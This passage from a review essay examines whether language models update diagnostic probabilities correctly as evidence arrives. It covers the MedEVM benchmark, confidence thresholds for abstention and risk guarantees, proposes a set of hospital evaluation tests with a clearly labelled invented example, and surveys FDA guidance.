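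*Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, September 2026) introduces MedEVM, a benchmark that measures both calibration and selective prediction as evidence arrives. It is built from 1,050 published case reports. A model sees ten candidate diagnoses and then receives about 26 findings, one at a time. After each finding, it either waits or gives a final answer. The prompt tells it to answer as soon as the findings rule out all but one candidate.

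In one case, a 56-year-old man has gradually lost hearing in one ear. The first eight findings, including thick fluid and debris in the middle ear, fit more than one diagnosis. The ninth, a tissue sample full of branching fungal threads, identifies a fungus ball.

Feng and colleagues gave the whole sequence of findings to three models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol, to mark the point at which the evidence suffices. They kept only cases where all three picked the same finding and a fourth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, confirmed the choice three times. Five graduate students with medical backgrounds reviewed a random sample of 200 items, and a majority judged 94% of the annotations accurate.

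The researchers tested nine models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi families. Without reasoning, Qwen3 8B answered too early in 99.1% of cases. Stronger models also waited too long. Kimi K2.5 answered early in 15.8% of cases and at the right point in 43.7%, but in about a third it never answered, even after seeing everything.

The table shows what happened when Feng and colleagues switched on reasoning for seven of the models. Accuracy is the share of submitted diagnoses that were correct. The researchers calculated expected calibration error from the token probabilities of the ten candidates.

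| Model | Early | Early, reasoning | Accuracy | Accuracy, reasoning | ECE | ECE, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 99.1% | 99.7% | 10.9% | 11.3% | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3 14B | 78.6% | 99.7% | 30.5% | 12.0% | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3 32B | 35.3% | 99.6% | 59.2% | 13.9% | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3 235B | 49.7% | 99.6% | 55.4% | 17.3% | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 41.0% | 94.9% | 70.2% | 37.8% | 0.36 | 0.76 |
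| Qwen3.8 27B | 36.6% | 94.1% | 72.9% | 36.8% | 0.31 | 0.74 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 24.6% | 97.3% | 70.5% | 28.5% | 0.37 | 0.40 |

Reasoning made calculated posteriors almost exact in Filbry and colleagues' protein task, but here it led models to answer at the wrong time. These findings are compatible because models in the protein task had to give a probability after every result but did not have to decide whether to stop.

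The rise in calibration error is weaker evidence than the fall in accuracy. Feng and colleagues read the token probabilities after the written reasoning, when a model has often already named its diagnosis. The average gap between the two leading candidates was then at least 99 percentage points in the Qwen models but only 36 in DeepSeek, where calibration error barely rose. The calibration measure also pools every turn before a model stops, so a model that stops early contributes mostly turns with little evidence. Sampling the reasoning several times at a fixed turn would show more clearly whether reasoning makes the probabilities worse.

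### Is every early answer a mistake?

MedEVM counts an answer as early if any other candidate is still possible. Doctors often can't wait that long. If a patient has a 95% chance of meningitis and the decisive test takes a day, treating immediately is the right decision, and a model that recommended it would have made no updating error. In the benchmark, waiting carries no penalty and the prompt requires near-certainty, so the same answer violates the instructions.

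Feng and colleagues' case selection makes early decisions look worse. They required three models to agree on one decisive finding, which favours cases settled by a late biopsy or scan. On average, the chosen finding was the 21st. The annotating models also saw the later findings, so they may have judged the earlier ones with hindsight. The models could also share a mistaken view of what a finding rules out, and the students checked only a sample.

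These objections explain only a small part of the results. When the researchers allowed answers up to two findings early, 85.5% to 98.4% of the answers given with reasoning still counted as premature. Most early answers also had a high risk of being wrong. Without reasoning, Qwen3 8B's early answers were right 10.4% of the time, about the same as guessing among ten candidates. Qwen3.8 27B's were right 47.1% of the time, which would justify answering only if a mistake were no worse than a delay.

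Feng and colleagues measured how much the early answers reduced accuracy by rerunning those cases and blocking any answer until the decisive finding had arrived. Accuracy rose by 29.6 to 48.4 percentage points, depending on the model. Qwen3.8 27B improved from 47.1% to 82.8%, so it could usually recognise the diagnosis once it had the evidence. But a perfect Bayesian who had to answer early would also do better with more evidence, so the gain measures the value of the findings the models missed. A hospital can't copy the method because nobody knows in advance which finding will be decisive.

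One system that could work in practice asks the model to propose a diagnosis, then to check in a separate chat whether the findings so far support that diagnosis over the others. The system also retrieves notes on how to tell similar diseases apart. Accuracy rose with this system by 12.0 to 51.1 percentage points in five models, counting unanswered cases as errors. Claude Opus 4.8 gained the most, from 34.2% to 85.3%. Much of that gain came from answering more often, as the model had left 59.8% of cases unanswered without the system.

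### Reordered, repeated and misleading findings

When Feng and colleagues shuffled the findings that came before the decisive one, the outcome changed in 29.0% to 52.9% of cases. But a model that stops early sees different evidence in each order, so even a perfect Bayesian with a stopping threshold might give different diagnoses.

The fairer comparison is between runs that both reached the decisive finding and so had seen the same evidence. Their probabilities for the ten candidates were very similar, but their final outcomes differed in 6.2% to 20.6% of cases, excluding Qwen3 8B, which almost never reached that finding. Some of this difference may be general instability, since reassigning the letters A to J among the candidates, which should have no effect, changed 9.7% to 28.8% of outcomes over full runs.

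In another test, the researchers either repeated an earlier finding or added an irrelevant sentence, such as one about the weather. Neither addition gave the model new information about the patient, but its next response differed between the two versions in 5.5% to 34.4% of comparisons. This is direct evidence that the model mishandles repeated findings, though it doesn't show whether the model counted the finding twice or was simply distracted by the repetition.

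For 318 cases, Feng and colleagues also wrote a weak and a strong finding that each pointed to the same wrong diagnosis. In the hearing-loss case, a test result suggested ordinary fluid behind the eardrum. When they inserted the finding early, the strong version raised the probability of the wrong diagnosis by 11.1 to 24.6 points more than the weak one. It also reduced accuracy by 1.0 to 26.7 points. Stronger evidence for a diagnosis should raise its probability more, even when the diagnosis is wrong, so the larger increase in probability isn't an error.

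More troublingly, the wrong diagnosis was still 4.4 to 12.5 percentage points more probable with the strong version after all the original findings had arrived. Suppose two diagnoses are initially equally likely and a biopsy favours the correct one by 1,000 to 1. A misleading finding that favours the other by 10 to 1 should then raise the probability of the wrong diagnosis from 0.1% to only 1%. If the decisive findings were as strong as the annotators believed, the models gave them too little weight.

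### Do models follow a stated threshold?

If a model doesn't hold off on answering by itself, the prompt could specify how confident it must be before it answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposed stating such confidence thresholds in evaluation instructions. Evaluations usually reward guessing because they score a wrong answer no lower than an abstention. In one version of the rule, a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention t, so a model should answer only when its probability of being correct is above t.

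*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reviews a test of four frontier models that used this rule. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at 75% and 90% they all scored worse than a model that always abstained. Moon then studied 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on short factual questions. With the threshold at 75%, they abstained on 20% of questions. Adding one line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%.

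That increase does not show that the models had started to follow the rule. With the extra line in the prompt, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% reduced abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, it reduced abstention by 5.5 points. Some models also declined a question at one threshold and answered it at a higher one, which no fixed probability can explain. The worst model did this on 40% of the questions.

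Moon also told the models how likely their answer was to be correct, so they only had to compare that probability with the threshold. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly. The larger Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 on this test, but its abstention rate on ordinary questions rose by only 3.4 points between the two thresholds.

Stronger models have similar difficulties. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, how often models abstained hardly changed as the penalty for a mistake rose from 0.1 to 100 points, against one point for a correct answer. With a penalty of 10, answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being correct is above 10/11, or 91%. On a set of very hard questions with penalties of 10 or more, having a program apply the threshold for each penalty to GPT-5 mini's stated confidence improved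 its average score from −0.54 to −0.09, after adjusting for the size of the penalty. All ten models tested still scored below zero, the score for always abstaining, because the program corrected the decision rule but relied on stated confidence that was far too high.

Despite these failures, some models can use their own uncertainty to decide whether to answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) measured models' confidence in their answers to 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then repeated the questions with an option to abstain. GPT-4o, an older model, abstained much more often when its confidence had been low. In Gemma 3 27B, the researchers changed the internal activations associated with confidence, and abstention ranged from 66.5% when they lowered confidence to 7.0% when they raised it.

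But GPT-4o used this confidence inefficiently. When it had to answer, it got 63.7% of questions right. When it could choose, it answered 43% of them and got 69.1% of those right. On a separate set of similar questions, its confidence had an AUROC of 0.90. If the AUROC was the same here, answering the 43% of questions with the highest confidence would have given an accuracy of at least 81%. Stating a threshold did not reliably fix this, because the response depended on the wording. The prompt that worked for other models had almost no effect on Gemma, and Kumaran and colleagues had to choose from 20 paraphrases to find one that affected it.

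A model can also lower the error rate among its answers by withholding answers indiscriminately. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) checked for this by making models guess after each abstention. When they told GPT-5 mini it could say "I don't know", it withheld 88% of the answers that would have been wrong, but also 53% of those that would have been right. Their full prompt, which includes the rewards, a request for a confidence figure and principles about honesty, raised coverage from 29% to 56%, with a selective risk of 35.5%. A simple threshold on stated confidence gave a slightly lower risk of 32.3% at the same coverage, although the full prompt did better than the threshold on two other models.

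Training is another option. *Honesty over Accuracy* (November 2025) rewarded models for correct answers and penalised mistakes but not abstentions. It reports that separate models, each trained for one fixed penalty, did better than a single model that had to adapt to whichever penalty the prompt gave.

### Guarantees and unfinished cases

A hospital may want more than a model's promise to abstain. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, describe a way to choose a threshold that keeps selective risk below a set limit. They run the model on past cases with known answers and, for each candidate threshold, count the errors among the n answers that pass. They then add a margin for chance:

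upper limit on selective risk = observed error rate + √(ln(1/γ) / 2n)

Here γ is the accepted chance that the limit is too low. With 60 errors in 1,000 answers and γ = 5%, the limit is 6% + 3.9% = 9.9%, which meets a target of 10%. Trying 20 thresholds makes a misleadingly good result more likely, so γ must be divided by 20 for each one. The limit then rises to 11.5%, which misses the target. Dong and Shinnou's pseudocode omits this correction, so software that followed it would not have the guarantee they prove.

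The guarantee covers the average over all answers. In the example with two populations, a model that neglected base rates had an overall error rate of 10%, so with enough past cases it could meet a limit of 12%. Yet 92% of its positive diagnoses in the screening group were wrong.

The proof also requires new cases to come from the same distribution as the past ones. In Moon's tests, answering only when recalibrated confidence was at least 75% scored better than always abstaining if the calibration data came from the same questions, but worse if it came from a different set of trivia questions. The component that Terven and colleagues trained had the same problem on a second set of questions.

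A similar change occurs within a single case if a hospital calibrates a threshold on complete records and then applies it as results arrive. Answers given with 90% confidence might be right nine times in ten after 25 findings but four times in ten after three. The calibration data include no partial records, so the guarantee doesn't cover answers based on them.

Checking confidence after every finding also gives a wrong diagnosis many chances to pass the threshold. Suppose random variation in the model's confidence lifts a wrong diagnosis over the threshold 2% of the time. If a system checks 20 times and the variations are independent, the wrong diagnosis has a 33% chance of passing at least once, and the case ends the first time a diagnosis passes.

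If a Bayesian with the correct prior and likelihoods stops the first time its probability for a diagnosis reaches 95%, that diagnosis will be right at least 95% of the time, however often it has checked. This guarantee follows from the martingale property. An updating error can remove it even when the model is perfectly calibrated on complete cases.

Calibrating the whole procedure can restore the guarantee. Researchers would reveal the evidence in each past case in its original order, run the system until it stopped, and count one outcome per case. The resulting limit would apply on average across cases, but not to answers given at a particular stage. It would no longer hold if the system's decisions to wait led doctors to order different tests, because new cases would then develop differently from the past ones.

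## How to evaluate a model's uncertainty before high-stakes use

A hospital can test for most of the errors described so far with two sets of cases. The first consists of short vignettes in which the hospital chooses the prior and the likelihood ratios, so Bayes' rule gives the correct answer. The second consists of past patients with known final diagnoses, with their findings presented in the order they arrived. The hospital should test the exact system staff will use, with the same model version, prompt, reasoning mode and access to code, because changing any of these can change the results substantially.

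The hospital should ask the model each question roughly ten times, using a new chat each time. The spread of the answers shows how much they vary when the prompt stays the same. A change after reordering the findings means little unless it is larger than that variation. Log-odds are the best scale for comparing changes, because evidence of a given strength should shift the log-odds by the same amount at any prior.

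### Eight tests

| Test | What the hospital changes | What it measures | Failure it detects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded evidence | Strength of a new finding, for or against the diagnosis | Change in log-odds as a share of the change Bayes' rule requires, in each direction | Under-updating, over-updating, or a bias towards bad news |
| Neutral evidence | Adds a finding with a likelihood ratio of 1 | Change in log-odds, which should be zero | Treating every detail as relevant |
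| Repeated evidence | Adds a second copy of a finding | Change in log-odds, which should be zero | Double counting |
| Reordered evidence | Order of independent findings | Spread of the final answers beyond the baseline | Order effects |
| Base rate | Stated prevalence, with the same findings | Change in the final log-odds as a share of the change in the prior's | Base-rate neglect |
| Earlier estimate | A previous probability calculated from the same data | Change in log-odds, which should be zero | Treating an old conclusion as new evidence |
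| Staged cases | Reveals a past patient's findings one at a time | Calibration and selective risk at each stage and in each prevalence group | Premature answers, and thresholds that fail for some groups |
| Stated costs | Costs of a missed case and a false alarm | Expected cost of the model's choices, compared with the choices its probabilities imply | Decisions that ignore the stated probability |

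The test of graded evidence could describe a patient with a 20% chance of disease and one finding, with a likelihood ratio of 1/9, 1/3, 3 or 9. The correct answers are 2.7%, 7.7%, 42.9% and 69.2%, respectively. The base-rate test could keep the ratio at 9 and change the prevalence from 1% to 10% to 50%, for which the correct answers are 8.3%, 50% and 90%. In the earlier-estimate test, the prompt must include the source of the estimate. The experiment on intensive-care records was hard to interpret because this information was missing.

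The benchmark by Feng and colleagues is a useful template for presenting cases in stages, but it ends each case at the model's first answer, so its later stages include only the cases in which the model chose to wait. A hospital should ask for a probability at every stage and continue after the model answers, so that every stage covers the same patients.

A simpler measure is how often new evidence corrects or spoils the leading diagnosis. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) recorded an agent's disease probabilities at each step of a diagnosis. Evidence changed the top-ranked disease from wrong to right in 22.7% of cases and from right to wrong in 0.7%. *From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026) followed 181 cases through six stages and found that wrong diagnoses were harder to change. Of 330 steps that started with a wrong diagnosis and brought a new fact, only 58 ended with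 the right one. In another 300 steps that started with a wrong diagnosis but brought no new fact, the diagnosis always stayed wrong, so the 58 corrections were probably responses to evidence rather than random variation.

The graded tests are also necessary because these counts don't measure whether the updates were the right size. Even a perfect Bayesian keeps a wrong leading diagnosis until enough evidence arrives.

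### An example with invented results

Suppose a hospital wants to let a model diagnose blood clots in the lung without review whenever the model is at least 95% confident. The hospital would use it for emergency patients, 20% of whom have a clot, and in a screening programme, where 1% do. The numbers in this table are invented, and the hospital set the limits before it saw any results.

| Test | Limit | Result | Outcome |
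|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting evidence, share of required change | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.95 | Pass |
| Opposing evidence, share of required change | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.55 | Fail |
| Neutral finding, change in log-odds | Under 0.1 | 0.05 | Pass |
| Repeated finding, change in log-odds | Under 0.1 | 0.40 | Fail |
| Reordered findings, extra spread in log-odds | Under 0.2 | 0.10 | Pass |
| Base rate, share of required change | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.50 | Fail |
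| Earlier estimate raised from 10% to 90%, change in log-odds | Under 0.2 | 0.15 | Pass |
| Choices that fit the stated probability and costs | At least 95% | 97% | Pass |
| Emergency, all results in: wrong "clot" answers | 5% | 6 of 300 (2%) | Pass |
| Emergency, all results in: wrong "no clot" answers | 3% | 12 of 900 (1.3%) | Pass |
| Emergency, history only: wrong "no clot" answers | 3% | 14 of 200 (7%) | Fail |
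| Screening, all results in: wrong "clot" answers | 5% | 8 of 40 (20%) | Fail |

The base-rate result explains the last row. Suppose the model is accurate for emergency patients. Changing the prevalence from 20% to 1% should lower its log-odds by 3.2, but they fall by only 1.6. The model therefore gives 95% for a screening patient whose correct probability is 80%, and that passes the threshold. Pooling the three rows that have complete results would hide this problem, because only 26 of their 1,240 answers (2.1%) are wrong.

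The model's weak response to opposing evidence is less dangerous than its response to repeated findings. A negative test that should lower a patient's probability of disease from 50% to 10% lowers it only to 23%, so the model will refer some healthy patients for unnecessary scans. Three extra copies of one finding would raise a probability from 20% to 45%.

On this evidence, the model should not answer alone in the screening programme, or for any patient whose test results are not yet available. For emergency patients with complete test results, its error rates are within the limits even after allowing for chance. But before letting the model answer alone for them, the hospital should use a program to remove duplicate findings, then repeat the evaluation. Until then, a doctor should check every answer.

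If doctors have time to check only some answers, the model's stated confidence may be a poor guide to which ones to check. In *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*, Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 mini, in reasoning mode, decide when 136 myeloma patients had moved to a new line of treatment. They then simulated what share of patients clinicians would have to review to leave errors in only 5% of patients. The share was 81.9% if clinicians reviewed patients in random order, 62.2% if they started with the model's least confident answers, and 44.6% if patients were ordered by how often clinicians had overturned similar decisions.

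That method applies Bayes' rule outside the model:

probability that a decision is wrong = (overturned decisions + 4 × prior) / (reviewed decisions + 4)

With a prior of 20% and three of six similar decisions overturned, the result is 3.8/10, or 38%. The prior comes partly from the same reviews, so the method counts some evidence twice, but the fixed weight of 4 limits the effect.

### Choosing the reference

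A computed posterior is the best reference for vignettes because it gives the correct size of each update. But the hospital supplies the likelihoods, so this reference can't show whether the model could estimate them itself.

Comparing the model's probabilities with later diagnoses tests it on real patients but requires many of them. In the disease example with 1% prevalence, the hospital would have to test about 930 people to get 100 positive results. About eight of those 100 people should be ill if the correct probability is 8.3%, compared with three if it is the under-updater's 2.9%. The difference is only about two standard errors. Later diagnoses can also be misleading if doctors order the decisive scan only for patients they already suspect are ill.

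An expert panel is useful when neither alternative exists, for example to decide whether a vague symptom is relevant. Panels are less suitable for judging how large an update should be, because a model that matched them could share clinicians' tendency to overestimate the probability of disease after a positive test.

### When the correct posterior is a range

A computed posterior assumes that the test's accuracy is known. Obradović and Ziegler (2026), in *Knowing Less After a Diagnostic Test*, show that when it isn't, the correct answer can be a range. Their main example is a 2020 study in Wuhan that compared chest CT scans for Covid with PCR, a laboratory test:

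| | PCR negative | PCR positive |
|---|---|---|
| CT negative | 105 | 21 |
| CT positive | 308 | 580 |

Obradović and Ziegler assume that PCR never gives a false positive but misses 10% of infected people. The 601 positive PCR results then imply about 668 infections, so about 67 infected patients had a negative PCR result. We can't tell from the study how many of those 67 had a positive CT scan. CT has a sensitivity of 96.9% and a specificity of 30.3% if all of them did, or 86.9% and 11.0% if none did.

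For a patient with a one-in-three chance of Covid, applying Bayes' rule to every sensitivity and specificity consistent with the data gives a probability of 33% to 41% after a positive scan and 5% to 37% after a negative one. Both ranges include the original 33.3%, so either result leaves the doctor less certain of the probability, an effect statisticians call dilation. It happens when the data can't distinguish an informative diagnostic test from a useless one, whose sensitivity and specificity add up to 100%. Obradović and Ziegler's statistical test could not rule out dilation for these scans, but this doesn't prove that it occurs.

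If a hospital takes PCR as the truth when scoring a model, CT has a sensitivity of 96.5% and a specificity of 25.4%, and the reference posterior after a negative scan is 6%. A model that answered 30% would appear to be 24 points too high, although the data allow that answer. A fairer score would be the answer's distance from the nearest end of the range of posteriors the data allow, with no penalty inside that range.

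Dilation can also be a reason to ignore a test result. Obradović and Ziegler consider a doctor who judges each option by its worst expected outcome. Since being ill is worse than being healthy with or without treatment, this doctor acts on the highest probability of illness in the range. With a treatment threshold of 35%, the doctor would not treat the patient before the scan but would treat after either result. By the doctor's own standard, skipping the scan would be better.

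That conclusion depends on the worst-case rule. A conventional Bayesian would assign probabilities to the possible accuracies of the scan and get a single posterior for each result. For example, if CT detected the 67 missed patients as often as the other infected ones, the posterior would be 41% after a positive scan and 6% after a negative one.

### Scoring revisions in words

Some clinical tools explain a diagnosis without giving a probability. For these, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, propose a set of 1-to-5 scales, one of which covers belief updating:

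| Score | Response to new evidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ignores important evidence or revises in the wrong direction |
| 2 | Recognises that the evidence matters but greatly overreacts or underreacts |
| 3 | Revises in the right direction without properly considering the prior or the strength of the evidence |
| 4 | Revises appropriately, with small errors in the amount |
| 5 | Combines the prior and the evidence in proportion, without neglecting base rates or counting related findings twice |

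Raters use this scale only when a case presents information in stages or otherwise shows a change of belief. Jiang and colleagues also point out that judging the confidence expressed in one case can't establish calibration, which requires many predictions with known outcomes.

The scale covers the right errors, but a score of 2 doesn't distinguish overreaction from underreaction, which need different remedies. Scores of 2 and 3 also overlap, since a model that greatly overreacts in the right direction fits both. A sensible conclusion on one case is weak evidence against base-rate neglect, because a model can reach it without using the base rate. Raters could test for this by giving the model pairs of cases that differ only in prevalence. Jiang and colleagues have not yet tested whether different raters agree on the scores or whether the scores measure what they should.

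### Is coherence necessary if predictions are accurate?

One argument against requiring coherence is that patients benefit from accurate predictions rather than from consistent probabilities. The earlier coherence experiments showed that non-Bayesian updates sometimes predict better, so a hospital that rejected every incoherent model could reject the most accurate one.

A model can be accurate in one group of patients because its errors cancel out, as in GPT-4's estimate for breast cancer after a positive test. In a group with a different base rate, the errors might no longer cancel out. Coherence tests can expose such problems before a hospital has enough outcomes to detect them, especially for rare diseases.

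The answer depends on which kind of coherence is at issue. If a model gives different answers q to the same evidence, and p is the true probability, then

average of (q − p)² = (average q − p)² + variance of q

Suppose a model answers 20% when it sees a patient's findings in one order and 60% when it sees them in the other. Answering 40% both times would improve its expected Brier score by 0.04, whatever the true probability is. This kind of inconsistency always reduces accuracy if the order carries no information about the patient. A hospital should therefore require consistent answers when it reorders or repeats findings. It can treat a mismatch between the model's answer and the likelihoods it states as a reason to investigate, but not as a failure by itself.

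### What regulators and reporting guidelines ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has increasingly asked about uncertainty. The FDA's published summary of a November 2024 advisory committee meeting recommends that evaluations of generative AI devices include uncertainty estimates, error rates, stress tests and measures of repeatability. In January 2025 draft guidance on AI devices in general, the FDA asked manufacturers to report performance with confidence intervals, for important subgroups and at different decision thresholds.

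The draft lists likelihood ratios among its example metrics. A doctor can use these to decide how far to update after reading the device's answer, but they don't measure whether the device itself updates correctly.

In August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that is not guidance and sets no requirements. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA clearance, lists the ten elements the FDA paper proposes for testing. One covers calibration and deferring to clinicians, with false confidence counted as a safety failure. Others cover premature closure, repeated runs, paraphrased questions and the order of inputs.

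These elements overlap with the reordering and staged tests above. But none of the ten, as Innolitics describes them, tests whether a probability changes by the right amount when the evidence or the base rate changes. A model that neglects base rates could still give stable answers when the evidence is reordered and be well calibrated at the one hospital that tested it.

According to the law firm WSGR, the paper also suggests comparing open-ended answers with a clinical reference standard, a panel of qualified clinicians, or typical clinical performance. Typical clinical performance would be a poor standard for updating, because clinicians overestimate the probability of disease so much after positive tests.

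*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (2025) gives researchers a checklist of what a study should report, with 19 main items and 50 subitems. Following it can make an evaluation easier to judge, but it doesn't set a standard that a model must meet.

### The same tests for forecasts

Several of these tests also apply to forecasts of political and economic events. In Lu and Zhang's experiment, reading the news made Qwen2.5 7B's forecasts less accurate. Always answering with the base rate (15% of the events happened) would have given a Brier score of 0.128, better than the model's score before or after it read the news.

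The much newer GPT-6.1 Sol responded about equally to supporting and opposing facts in Jhang's experiment with everyday scenes, but the experiment had no standard for how much the model should have updated. Before acting on such a model's forecasts, an institution could give the model a second copy of the same news story and check that its forecasts stay the same, as they should. It could also compare the forecasts with outcomes, separately for rare and common events.
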